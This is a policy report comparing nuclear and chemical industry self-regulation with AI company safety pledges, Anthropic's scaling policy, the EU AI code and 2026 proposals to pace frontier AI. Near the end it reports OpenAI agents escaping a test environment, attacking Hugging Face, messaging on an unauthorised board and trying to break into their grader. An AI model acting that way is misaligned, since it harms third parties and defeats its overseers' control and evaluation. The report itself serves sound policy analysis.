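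For AI, the paper describes a hypothetical five-year agreement between the NATO countries and China to cap the computing power used in training. During that time, a new organisation would work out when members could safely relax the cap, taking account of rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and damage to society. If members could not agree on the organisation's conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. The paper acknowledges that a fixed end date lets developers who expect the cap to disappear spend the last year preparing to race.

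A member could also leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it. The paper bases this notice period on the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre. If an outsider started building one, members would have time to leave and stay ahead.

That reasoning holds when the threat is an outsider, but less well when it is a member that leaves. Such a member may already have large data centres running permitted services, and could switch them to training on the day its notice expires. It could also prepare before giving notice, leaving the others four months to respond to a plan that might be a year old. A longer notice period would help them, but would also hold every member back for longer while an outsider caught up.

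Ozone negotiators had less reason to worry about countries leaving. If a country left the Montreal Protocol and reopened its CFC factories, the damage would build up slowly, roughly in line with its output, and other countries could measure the gas in the air and take years to respond. AI capabilities grow much faster, and a single training run might be enough to cause a disaster. A country that leaves an AI agreement may also take with it the chips, models and research it received as an incentive to join, which would help it build the system the agreement was meant to prevent. By contrast, a country that leaves the ozone treaty keeps refrigerator factories that no longer need CFCs, so its membership has made it less harmful.

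Nuclear exporters have a partial answer to this problem. American nuclear cooperation agreements usually let the United States demand its equipment and material back if the buyer tests a bomb. An AI agreement could treat chips the same way, or members could hold keys that disable one another's data centres. The paper mentions the keys but does not rely on them. Neither measure could recover a copied model or undo what a country's engineers have learned.

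Governments are more willing to accept limits they can leave if their view of the risk changes, so making an agreement harder to leave also makes them less willing to join. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* proposes a withdrawal clause mainly because someone outside the agreement might be able to build frontier AI, and would omit the clause if no outsider could.

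## Industry bodies that companies could not afford to stay out of

Every American company that runs a nuclear power station lets engineers from other companies inspect it, although no law requires this. The inspections are run by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private body that the utilities set up after part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979. A panel appointed by President Carter had recommended creating such a body, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes the head of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, as calling INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

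The chemical industry started its own safety programme ten years after the Three Mile Island accident, but it achieved much less than the nuclear industry's programme. Frontier AI developers have had an industry body since 2023, and so far it has no inspections or penalties.

### How INPO inspects its members

INPO has its own expert staff and borrows others from member companies, so an engineer from one utility may spend two weeks examining another utility's plant. The industry helps write the standards, but INPO has the final say. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), an INPO executive explains that inspectors record a serious gap as an "area for improvement". Between visits, INPO collects and compares performance data from every plant.

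INPO grades each plant from 1 (best) to 5. It keeps the grades from the public, but chief executives see each other's grades at a yearly conference. Those with poor grades have to face peers whose businesses their plants could ruin. Secrecy probably makes plant staff more candid with inspectors, but it also means outsiders have to trust INPO's judgment of how safe the plants are.

If a plant's managers do not respond, INPO goes to the company's board. In 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant for years, and early in 1988 it sent the board a damning assessment. Soon afterwards the company's president resigned and its chairman retired early. INPO had less influence at first. According to slides published by CSIS, some members challenged it in its first five years, and senior executives responded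 with a review that gave it more authority.

### Why every operator joined

The utilities founded INPO because they believed that one accident could ruin them all. The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, which led Germany to close its own reactors, later supported that belief. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* describes the industry as recognising that each utility's actions affect all the others. But a utility could have benefited from the others' inspections without joining, so the shared danger cannot fully explain why every utility joined.

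Insurance is another reason plants stay in INPO. American law requires reactor operators to carry liability insurance. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if the damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own policy, every reactor operator in the country has to contribute. The maximum contribution is now more than $150 million per reactor. Devanney, who writes an opinionated blog on nuclear power, argues that this made the plants one another's insurers, and that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. His second claim may be too strong, but James Ellis, who used to run INPO, also lists insurance rates among the ways it holds members to account, since a plant with a poor grade pays a higher premium.

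The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also gives utilities a reason to stay in the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO has no legal power to close a plant, but it has twice shown its assessment of a member to the NRC, which does, and in one of those cases the NRC ordered a shutdown. The NRC also relies on INPO to oversee training programmes, so a utility that left would presumably have to satisfy the NRC directly.

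Some of what INPO asks for also saves money. Place told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, and a 1998 MIT study found that INPO's work had led to fewer unexpected shutdowns. Sharing lessons was easy for the early members because most were local monopolies that did not compete for customers.

Camacho notes that the United States has had no nuclear accident since INPO's founding. That record isn't all due to INPO, since the NRC also tightened its rules after 1979 and serious accidents were rare to begin with. INPO and the NRC also both missed a fault at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid.

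By April 2026, only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. An accident at any of them would hurt the whole industry, just as it would have in 1979. But most have never run a reactor, so they have no insurance premiums to reduce and no costly shutdowns to avoid. Aalo Atomics, one of the nine, says it is too early to commit until the NRC has decided how it will oversee small reactors. Several others may still join, but their hesitation suggests that insurers and the regulator did more than fear of a shared disaster to make companies join INPO.

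### Responsible Care, a club that expelled nobody

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Over the 1980s the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and polls found that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, which later lobbied for the chemical weapons treaty, launched Responsible Care, a programme that every member company had to adopt.

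The programme's codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. One code required continuing reductions in waste but let each company decide how large they would be. King and Lenox wrote in their 2000 study, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, that a company could have complied by using less office paper. Members assessed their own progress once a year. The association had a stated policy of removing companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never removed one.

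King and Lenox used data on 3,606 chemical facilities, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996 to test whether the programme worked. American factories have to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government. Because some chemicals are far more toxic than others, the study weighted 246 of them by the smallest spill that companies must legally report. One pound of a chemical with a one-pound threshold counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. The study then compared each facility's emissions with the normal level for its size and line of business.

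Members of Responsible Care were dirtier than comparable companies when the programme began, and they improved no faster afterwards. In the main analysis they improved more slowly, but that difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. That check depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The evidence is therefore too weak to say that the programme made its members worse. The whole industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, and after 1990 only non-members improved faster than before. King and Lenox suggest that public attention may have shifted to non-members. The study looked only at emissions, so it can't rule out that members became better at preventing accidents like the one at Bhopal.

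A dirty company has more to gain from such a club than a clean one. The badge makes it look like everyone else, and after an accident its lawyers can argue that it followed accepted practice. It can also pick up cheap improvements that cleaner firms made long ago. Economists call this adverse selection, because the club attracts the wrong members. Once the company has joined, the club shields it from pressure, so it has less reason to spend money on cleaning up, which economists call moral hazard. A club can limit both problems by inspecting its members and expelling the worst, which Responsible Care did not do. Even so, King and Lenox found no sign that clean companies were leaving or that dirty ones were rushing in after 1990.

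The study played a direct role in improving the programme, according to a federal report that King cites in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*. By 2002 the association had replaced the codes with a management system and required outside checks on plant security, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 members also needed an independent auditor to certify the management system, so they could no longer just vouch for themselves. But such an auditor mainly checks whether a company has proper procedures and follows them, and a factory with good procedures can still pollute more than its rivals.

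### Why one worked better than the other

Companies in each industry shared a reputation, but a nuclear accident could close every company's plants, whereas ordinary chemical pollution hurt other companies only if the public noticed it. The chemical association could therefore protect its members by improving the industry's image instead of its emissions. INPO's members also had far more to fear from a bad result, because their insurers, their boards and a regulator with the power to shut them down could learn of it. The chemical association offered help to companies that fell behind, an approach one of its board members described as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

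King and Lenox conclude that industry bodies probably need penalties, and that informed outsiders should impose them. This seems right, though we can't tell from two cases which difference mattered most. INPO also had fewer members and less competition among them, and neither is easy to copy.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Its admission rules are stricter than Responsible Care's were. Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* requires a company to show that it can build or deploy frontier models at scale. Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* defines these as models that outperform every model that has been in wide use for a year or more. The company must also publicly acknowledge the risks, publish guidelines for managing them, and show that its safety reviews can delay or stop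 a release. It must support safety research and promise at least three years of funding.

These criteria should stop a careless developer from using the Forum's name to look responsible, but they also leave the Forum with no influence over that developer. At the end of 2025 the Forum still had only six members. Neither Elon Musk's xAI nor any Chinese developer was among them.

Members have to do fairly little after joining. In March 2025 they signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats such as attempted theft, and dangerous capabilities. The Forum also runs expert groups, publishes guidance and manages a research fund. Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists 2025 revenue of $3 million and describes no inspections, grades or penalties. The membership criteria govern admission, but neither the criteria nor the report specifies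 what would happen to a member that stopped meeting them.

Companies also lose little by staying out. An outsider doesn't get the confidential warnings or a say in the guidance, but it can read most of the guidance for free. Membership doesn't seem to commit a company to much cooperation either. Meta had a seat on the Forum's board in 2025, yet in September 2026 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

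Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were by then planning a stronger body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would accredit independent auditors and set rules for reporting incidents, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, but the companies had not decided who could or must join. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that they modelled it on the private body that oversees American brokers. The law requires most brokers to join that body. Without such a law, an AI body would need another way to bring in reluctant companies, and competition law may limit how far it can punish them.

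An accident at one AI developer can harm the others to some extent. On 10 November 2026 Australia published the recommendations of a review into how an OpenAI agent had got into a government health website. The same day it announced mandatory safety rules for every frontier developer operating there, with a new regulator to enforce them (Piper Alderman, *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI*, 2026). The thresholds and penalties are still undecided. But AI companies compete for the same customers, so a developer may also profit from a rival's accident, which was very unlikely for a nuclear utility in 1979.

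### Would insurers make developers join?

Insurers have begun to ask AI companies for some of the information INPO's inspectors would want. Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026) reports that underwriters want test records, evaluation results and documents describing each model, and warns that an insurer may later use a company's answers to refuse a claim. Some insurers also run simulations to see how often a system makes errors, which Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* calls a de facto audit. Insurers do not appear to require membership of the Frontier Model Forum, and membership would tell them little because the Forum does not inspect anyone.

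The larger problem is that developers can't buy enough insurance for its terms to matter much. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic's copyright settlement alone cost $1.5 billion, thirty times as much, and that its insurance did not pay for all of it. In its IPO filing, Anthropic warns investors that the entire insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident (quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*). Many insurers are withdrawing cover, and by mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 American states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance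 Exposures*.

A nuclear operator that loses its insurance has to stop, but a large AI developer can carry on and pay claims itself until it goes bankrupt. After that, other people bear the losses, so even a well-priced policy would not make the developer take full account of a catastrophe. Insurance cannot compensate anyone for extinction, because nobody would be left to claim. It could still give developers a reason to fix smaller failures, such as agents that break into other companies' systems, and some of those fixes might also make a loss of control less likely.

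Some industry officials want the US government to cover the largest AI losses. The Price-Anderson Act gave nuclear operators similar protection by capping their liability, but in exchange they had to buy insurance and help pay for one another's accidents. A government could offer to cover AI developers only if they joined a body that inspected them, which would make staying out expensive. If it offered the cover without conditions, developers would have less reason to be careful and no new reason to join.

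## AI company pledges from 2023 to 2025 and what signing them brought

Governments at first offered AI developers nothing of commercial value, such as insurance or contracts, in return for safety promises. The White House got one set of promises in July 2023, and Britain and South Korea got another at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The European Union's July 2025 code of practice offers companies more, because it gives them an easier way to show that they obey a binding law.

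| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | EU code, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main request | Test models, protect them from theft and share information about risks | Set limits for severe risks, and do not build or release a model that would exceed them | Follow set practices for documenting models, respecting copyright and managing severe risks |
| Signatories | 7 at first, later 16 | 16 at first, later 20 | 26 at first |
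| What signing brings | Good publicity | Good publicity | Simpler proof of compliance and more legal certainty |
| What refusing costs | Nothing formal | Nothing formal | More work to prove compliance, and possibly more questions from the regulator |

### The White House commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They promised to have people attack their models before release to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), and to share what they learned about risks with governments and each other. They also promised to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run without safeguards. Other promises included rewarding outsiders who report flaws, marking AI-made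 images and sound, and publishing what their models can and cannot do.

The July version applied only to models more powerful than the industry's current best. A company some way behind the leaders could arguably release a new model without any obligations under it. In September the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model. Both versions were to last until regulations covered the same issues. Like the White House accord of September 2026, they had no enforcement mechanism, and nobody was responsible for checking whether companies kept their promises.

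*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checks 16 companies against the eight commitments. The team divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own words. They counted only evidence that each company had itself published by the end of 2024, not leaks or press reports. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

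The companies met 53.3% of the indicators on average. OpenAI did best, with 25 of the 30, or 83.3%. Apple did worst, with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Companies did worst at protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 published no evidence that they met any part of that promise, and none met all of it. The paper gives the average score for this commitment as 17% in its summary and 22.9% in its results, but only 17% is possible given the individual scores. Half the companies scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, and only those two had red-teamed their models for every danger on the White House's list. That list included biological weapons and AI systems acting autonomously, so some of the least-kept promises were among the most relevant to extinction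 risk.

Some of the high scores mean little. All 16 companies described their models' capabilities, which they would have done anyway to attract customers. The average for marking AI-made images and sound was 92.2%, partly because companies that make neither got the points automatically.

The low scores are also hard to interpret. Companies had promised to publish evidence for only one of the eight commitments, and a company with good security has reasons not to describe it. Some companies may have kept promises they never documented. Wang and colleagues recommend that future agreements require companies to report what they did and whether they would have done it without signing.

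The study can't answer that second question for the White House commitments. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69.0%, against 44.6% for the eight that signed in September 2023. Both groups had more than fifteen months to act before the cut-off, so the researchers suspect that the first group's existing practices already fitted the promises better. Studies of the NPT have the same selection problem. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other ten companies. Responsible Care's members did worse than the Forum's, but the Forum admits only companies that publish safety guidelines, and the study measured what companies published.

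### The Seoul promise to stop

On 21 May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* lists the Chinese developer Zhipu among the signatories, along with Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. No Chinese company had signed the White House commitments.

Each signatory promised to publish a framework for managing severe risks. The framework would state when a risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company reduced it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. The company would test its models for signs of approaching that threshold and describe the safeguards it would use to stay below it. If no safeguard was good enough, the company would not develop or deploy the model.

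Tech Monitor reported at the time that the signatories had pledged to consult governments or independent bodies when setting their thresholds, but had not agreed on a common definition of them. Two signatories with equally capable models could therefore keep the same promise while acting differently. If each model can explain some of the steps in making a dangerous virus, a company that set its threshold at giving a beginner any significant help must add safeguards that work or stop, while a company that set its threshold at guiding a beginner through the whole process can carry on.

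These terms made joining easy, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had signed by 7 February 2025. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, puts the total at 20, including Nvidia. The other three new signatories were the American start-up Magic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI.

The signatories had promised to publish their frameworks in time for the Paris summit of February 2025, but nobody could penalise those that didn't. By the end of that year, 12 of the 20 had published one, including xAI, Nvidia and all six members of the Frontier Model Forum, but none of the three Chinese companies.

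Reviewers rated the frameworks that did appear poorly. In 2025 researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored the twelve frameworks between 8% and 35% on 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. Companies generally didn't give a figure for how much risk was too much, or say what capability would make them pause development. The Future of Life Institute graded seven developers in July 2025 and gave none of them better than a D for its plans to keep very advanced AI under control. The institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, so it probably grades strictly, but SaferAI also gave low scores using more detailed criteria.

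A company that promises to stop gives up nothing until one of its models becomes too dangerous to release. It then has to decide whether to keep the promise and fall behind its rivals, which may have set higher thresholds or never signed.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic had made a similar promise on its own in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit. Its Responsible Scaling Policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each required. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. This commitment applied largely regardless of what its rivals did.

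Anthropic removed the promise on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) instead provides for a safety roadmap and risk reports with external review. The policy also has an appendix of commitments related to competitors, which was still in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) in July. Anthropic no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor.

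Anthropic said it had hoped the industry would agree on the risks, but this had not happened. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). The company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Semafor reports that an executive said unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", and that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

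To test this argument, suppose that four of the five developers in the earlier example each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, while the fifth is unusually careful and has only a 2% chance. The total risk is about 36%. If the careful developer stops, the risk falls to about 34%. But if the other four then take slightly less care, so that each one's risk rises to 11%, the total rises to about 37%, which is higher than before the pause.

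But Anthropic's promise applied only when its safeguards were inadequate, and by then its model might not be so safe. If its risk had risen to 30%, the total risk would be about 54%, falling to 34% if Anthropic stopped. The other four companies would each have to raise their risk from 10% to nearly 18% to cancel that benefit. Anthropic's argument is therefore weakest in the situation the promise was written for. In Anthropic's defence, this calculation leaves out the chance that a company weakened by a long pause could do less to make the next generation of models safer.

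Critics were more concerned about how the change affected Anthropic's credibility. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reports that many people who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such commitments by AI laboratories worthless. Many expect Anthropic to make some effort on safety, but not enough to interfere much with its business plans. He also asks why any other company should make a promise that Anthropic couldn't keep.

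OpenAI made its safeguards depend on its rivals before Anthropic did. In April 2025 it said that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Each company can defend such a clause as reasonable, but if all of them have one, the least careful developer can lower the standard for everyone. Anthropic had also signed the Seoul commitments, which contain much the same promise not to develop a model that it can't make safe. The Seoul signatories set up no body that could rule on whether Anthropic's new policy breaks that promise.

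As an intermediate option, Anthropic could have promised to pause if certain named rivals promised the same. This would have worked like a minimum participation clause, although Anthropic would still have needed to know whether the others were keeping their word. The new policy recommends safety measures for the whole industry, but no other company has to adopt them.

The original policy had some lasting influence. GovAI notes that company frameworks of this kind have served as a foundation for California's and New York's laws on frontier AI and for the EU's AI Act. A company that loses money by keeping a promise has good reason to want a law that requires its rivals to do the same.

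### The EU code and the law behind it

The AI Act is a binding law for any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. General-purpose models are the versatile systems behind products such as chatbots and AI agents. Providers of the most advanced models must address risks of large-scale harm, including biological and nuclear incidents and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). These duties took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce them for another year.

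The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how companies can meet these duties. Thirteen independent experts drew it up, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The transparency chapter includes a form for documenting a model, and the safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

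A company can show that it complies with the Act by signing the code and following it. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than they would have if they proved compliance in other ways. When it checks signatories, the Commission concentrates on whether they follow the code. It also said it would treat signatories that couldn't apply every measure immediately as acting in good faith. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect smaller fines.

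A company that refuses to sign must still obey the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it must report its own measures and explain why they are sufficient, for example by comparing them with the code point by point. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models, because the Commission knows less about what the company is doing. The nuclear suppliers' rule of 1992 had a similar effect on states outside the NPT.

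The Act largely solves the free-rider problem within the European market. Developers that refused the Seoul commitments had no duty to set a threshold, but those that refuse the code must still manage severe risks if they operate in Europe. The code can let signatories withdraw at any time, without the months of notice that arms treaties require, because they would still have to comply with the Act.

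### Meta refuses and xAI signs one chapter

Twenty-six companies had signed the European Commission's AI code by 1 August 2025, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The Commission's list has since changed and now includes 21 companies that signed the whole code, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, three of the largest Chinese developers, are not on the list.

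Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond what the Act required. Meta had signed both the White House and the Seoul commitments, which required less detail and which no regulator enforced. Its choices fit Barrett's finding that an agreement attracts more members when it requires less of them, though Meta may simply have disliked this particular text.

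Kaplan's first complaint also casts doubt on the main benefit the Commission offers signatories, which is legal certainty. A company that thinks the code demands more than the law may see signing as making new promises that a regulator can hold against it. It could then find that proving compliance in its own way is worth the extra work.

Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, so it must show in other ways that it meets the AI Act's rules on transparency and copyright. It called the code's copyright provisions "clearly over-reach" and said that other parts would do great harm to innovation, according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Google signed the whole code but warned that parts of the AI Act could have unintended consequences.

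If the Commission had required companies to accept all three chapters or none, xAI might have stayed out completely. Separate chapters let it accept the rules on catastrophic risk without those on copyright, which have little to do with extinction. An agreement aimed only at extinction risk could attract some developers that object to broader regulation. But separate chapters also let companies avoid the ones they find most burdensome, and for another developer that might be the safety chapter.

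Bertuzzi reported that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The code is legally optional, but the complaint has some basis, since companies that want to sell in Europe gain little by refusing and are close to being expected to sign. Governments outside Europe can resent that pressure even when their companies accept it, and most of the developers that the safety chapter is meant to cover are based in the United States.

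### What changed in August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and order a company to reduce risks, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). It can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The EU had postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 or later, but it did not postpone these powers.

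The percentage exceeds the fixed sum for any company with turnover above €500 million, and a developer with €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. A developer might still accept that fine if being first with a powerful model was worth more, just as some regions in Nordhaus's climate club chose to pay the tariff. Losing the European market would be a stronger penalty, and Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to it.

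The Commission's AI Office, which handles general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests for information within a month. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates them to 24 August, and *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (Mondaq) to 29 August. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not joined the informal talks the office held before it had the power to punish them.

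Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative. He says the office now expects companies to have either signed the code or complied with its three chapters in another way. If he is right, the office uses the code as its standard even for companies that rejected it, and Meta has gained little by refusing to sign. The Commission has not named the companies that received the safety questions, so outsiders can't check whether Meta gets more of them than signatories do.

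Signing has not protected companies from investigation. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both signed the whole code, about their AI agents' escapes from test environments. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked for more details, including how the companies had changed their safety practices and whether newer models were becoming harder to monitor. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent questions and was assessing the answers.

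These cases could make the code more or less attractive. A company deciding whether to sign may conclude that signatories get no leniency when something goes wrong. But the Commission would probably have questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about such serious incidents whether or not they had signed. If it treats them more leniently than a non-signatory because they can show they followed the code, other developers will have a better reason to join. If it finds that they didn't follow the code and does nothing, the code will have the same weakness as Responsible Care.

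The AI Act may also not cover testing, the most dangerous part of a developer's work. Some lawyers say it applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepts that the rules don't apply during testing, but says they do once a model escapes and affects the EU market. On that reading, the Commission can't enforce the rules on a model in testing until after it escapes. This is a serious gap for extinction risk, because a developer could lose control of a model it never intended to sell.

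Even for models on the market, the regulator relies heavily on what companies tell it. In November, three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations itself, including how much computing power a company uses and what its safety tests found.

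## The 2026 attempt to slow frontier development together

In July 2026, shortly before European regulators gained enforcement powers, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the US government to help prepare for slowing the whole AI industry down. Its 1,386 signatories from frontier developers include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, a cofounder of Google DeepMind, and Amodei of Anthropic. They warned that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then outgrow people's ability to understand or control them. They added that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone.

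The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", so that the option would exist if needed. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, so an employee who doubted that a slowdown was necessary could still sign. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be needed. Such knowledge helps when each party is waiting for others to join. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. Ilya Sutskever, who now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, thought that pacing would work only internationally, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

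The signatures did not commit any employer to anything. But OpenAI and Anthropic posted messages of support from their official accounts, according to *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* by Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. Fist and Khan favour preparing now through measures that would do little harm if the risk turned out to be exaggerated.

Also in July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated test environment, and hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board and tried to break into the system that was grading them, according to the law firm Holland & Knight.

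### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei gave the Hugging Face incident as one of his two reasons for slowing down. He feared that within six to twelve months, a swarm that was more capable but no better behaved could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. His other reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was doing more of the work of building its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement.

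Amodei thinks that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He believes that current models can teach them a great deal, so an extra year or two would now be well spent. He proposed three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives independent assessors lasting, employee-like access. They check how the company trains its models as well as the finished product, and they report incidents.
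- **Coordination among companies in democracies.** Frontier developers agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- **Coordination with authoritarian states.** Democratic governments seek agreements with governments such as China's, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators immediately, without waiting for its rivals. Coordination among companies would be much more demanding. Holland & Knight describe a possible arrangement in which a model that could break into software by itself at a certain success rate, for example, would have to pass agreed safety checks before its developer could continue. Companies could also limit the computing power they use, how they structure training runs, or how far they let AI improve AI.

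Amodei was inviting China to cooperate while trying to preserve an American lead over it. The Indian Express reports that he also wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from reaching China. The state newspaper China Daily called the plan a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

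Altman replied the same day that he agreed about pacing and that OpenAI would also host embedded evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, publicly agreed too, according to Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). But Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. The exchange also left open how much slower the companies should go, how anyone would measure it, and what a company would lose by carrying on as before, so it was impossible to tell who had joined.

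### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Almost any contract does that to some extent, so courts forbid only unreasonable restraints. They usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, an approach called the rule of reason. But a few kinds of agreement are illegal per se, meaning courts condemn them without considering any justification. These include price fixing and agreements among competitors to limit output. If every baker in a town agrees to bake fewer loaves, bread becomes more expensive even if they never discuss prices.

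Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains why a court might treat a joint pause as an output restriction. Developers that promise each other to stop work on new models are agreeing to keep products off the market. If a court did treat the pause this way, their safety reasons would not matter.

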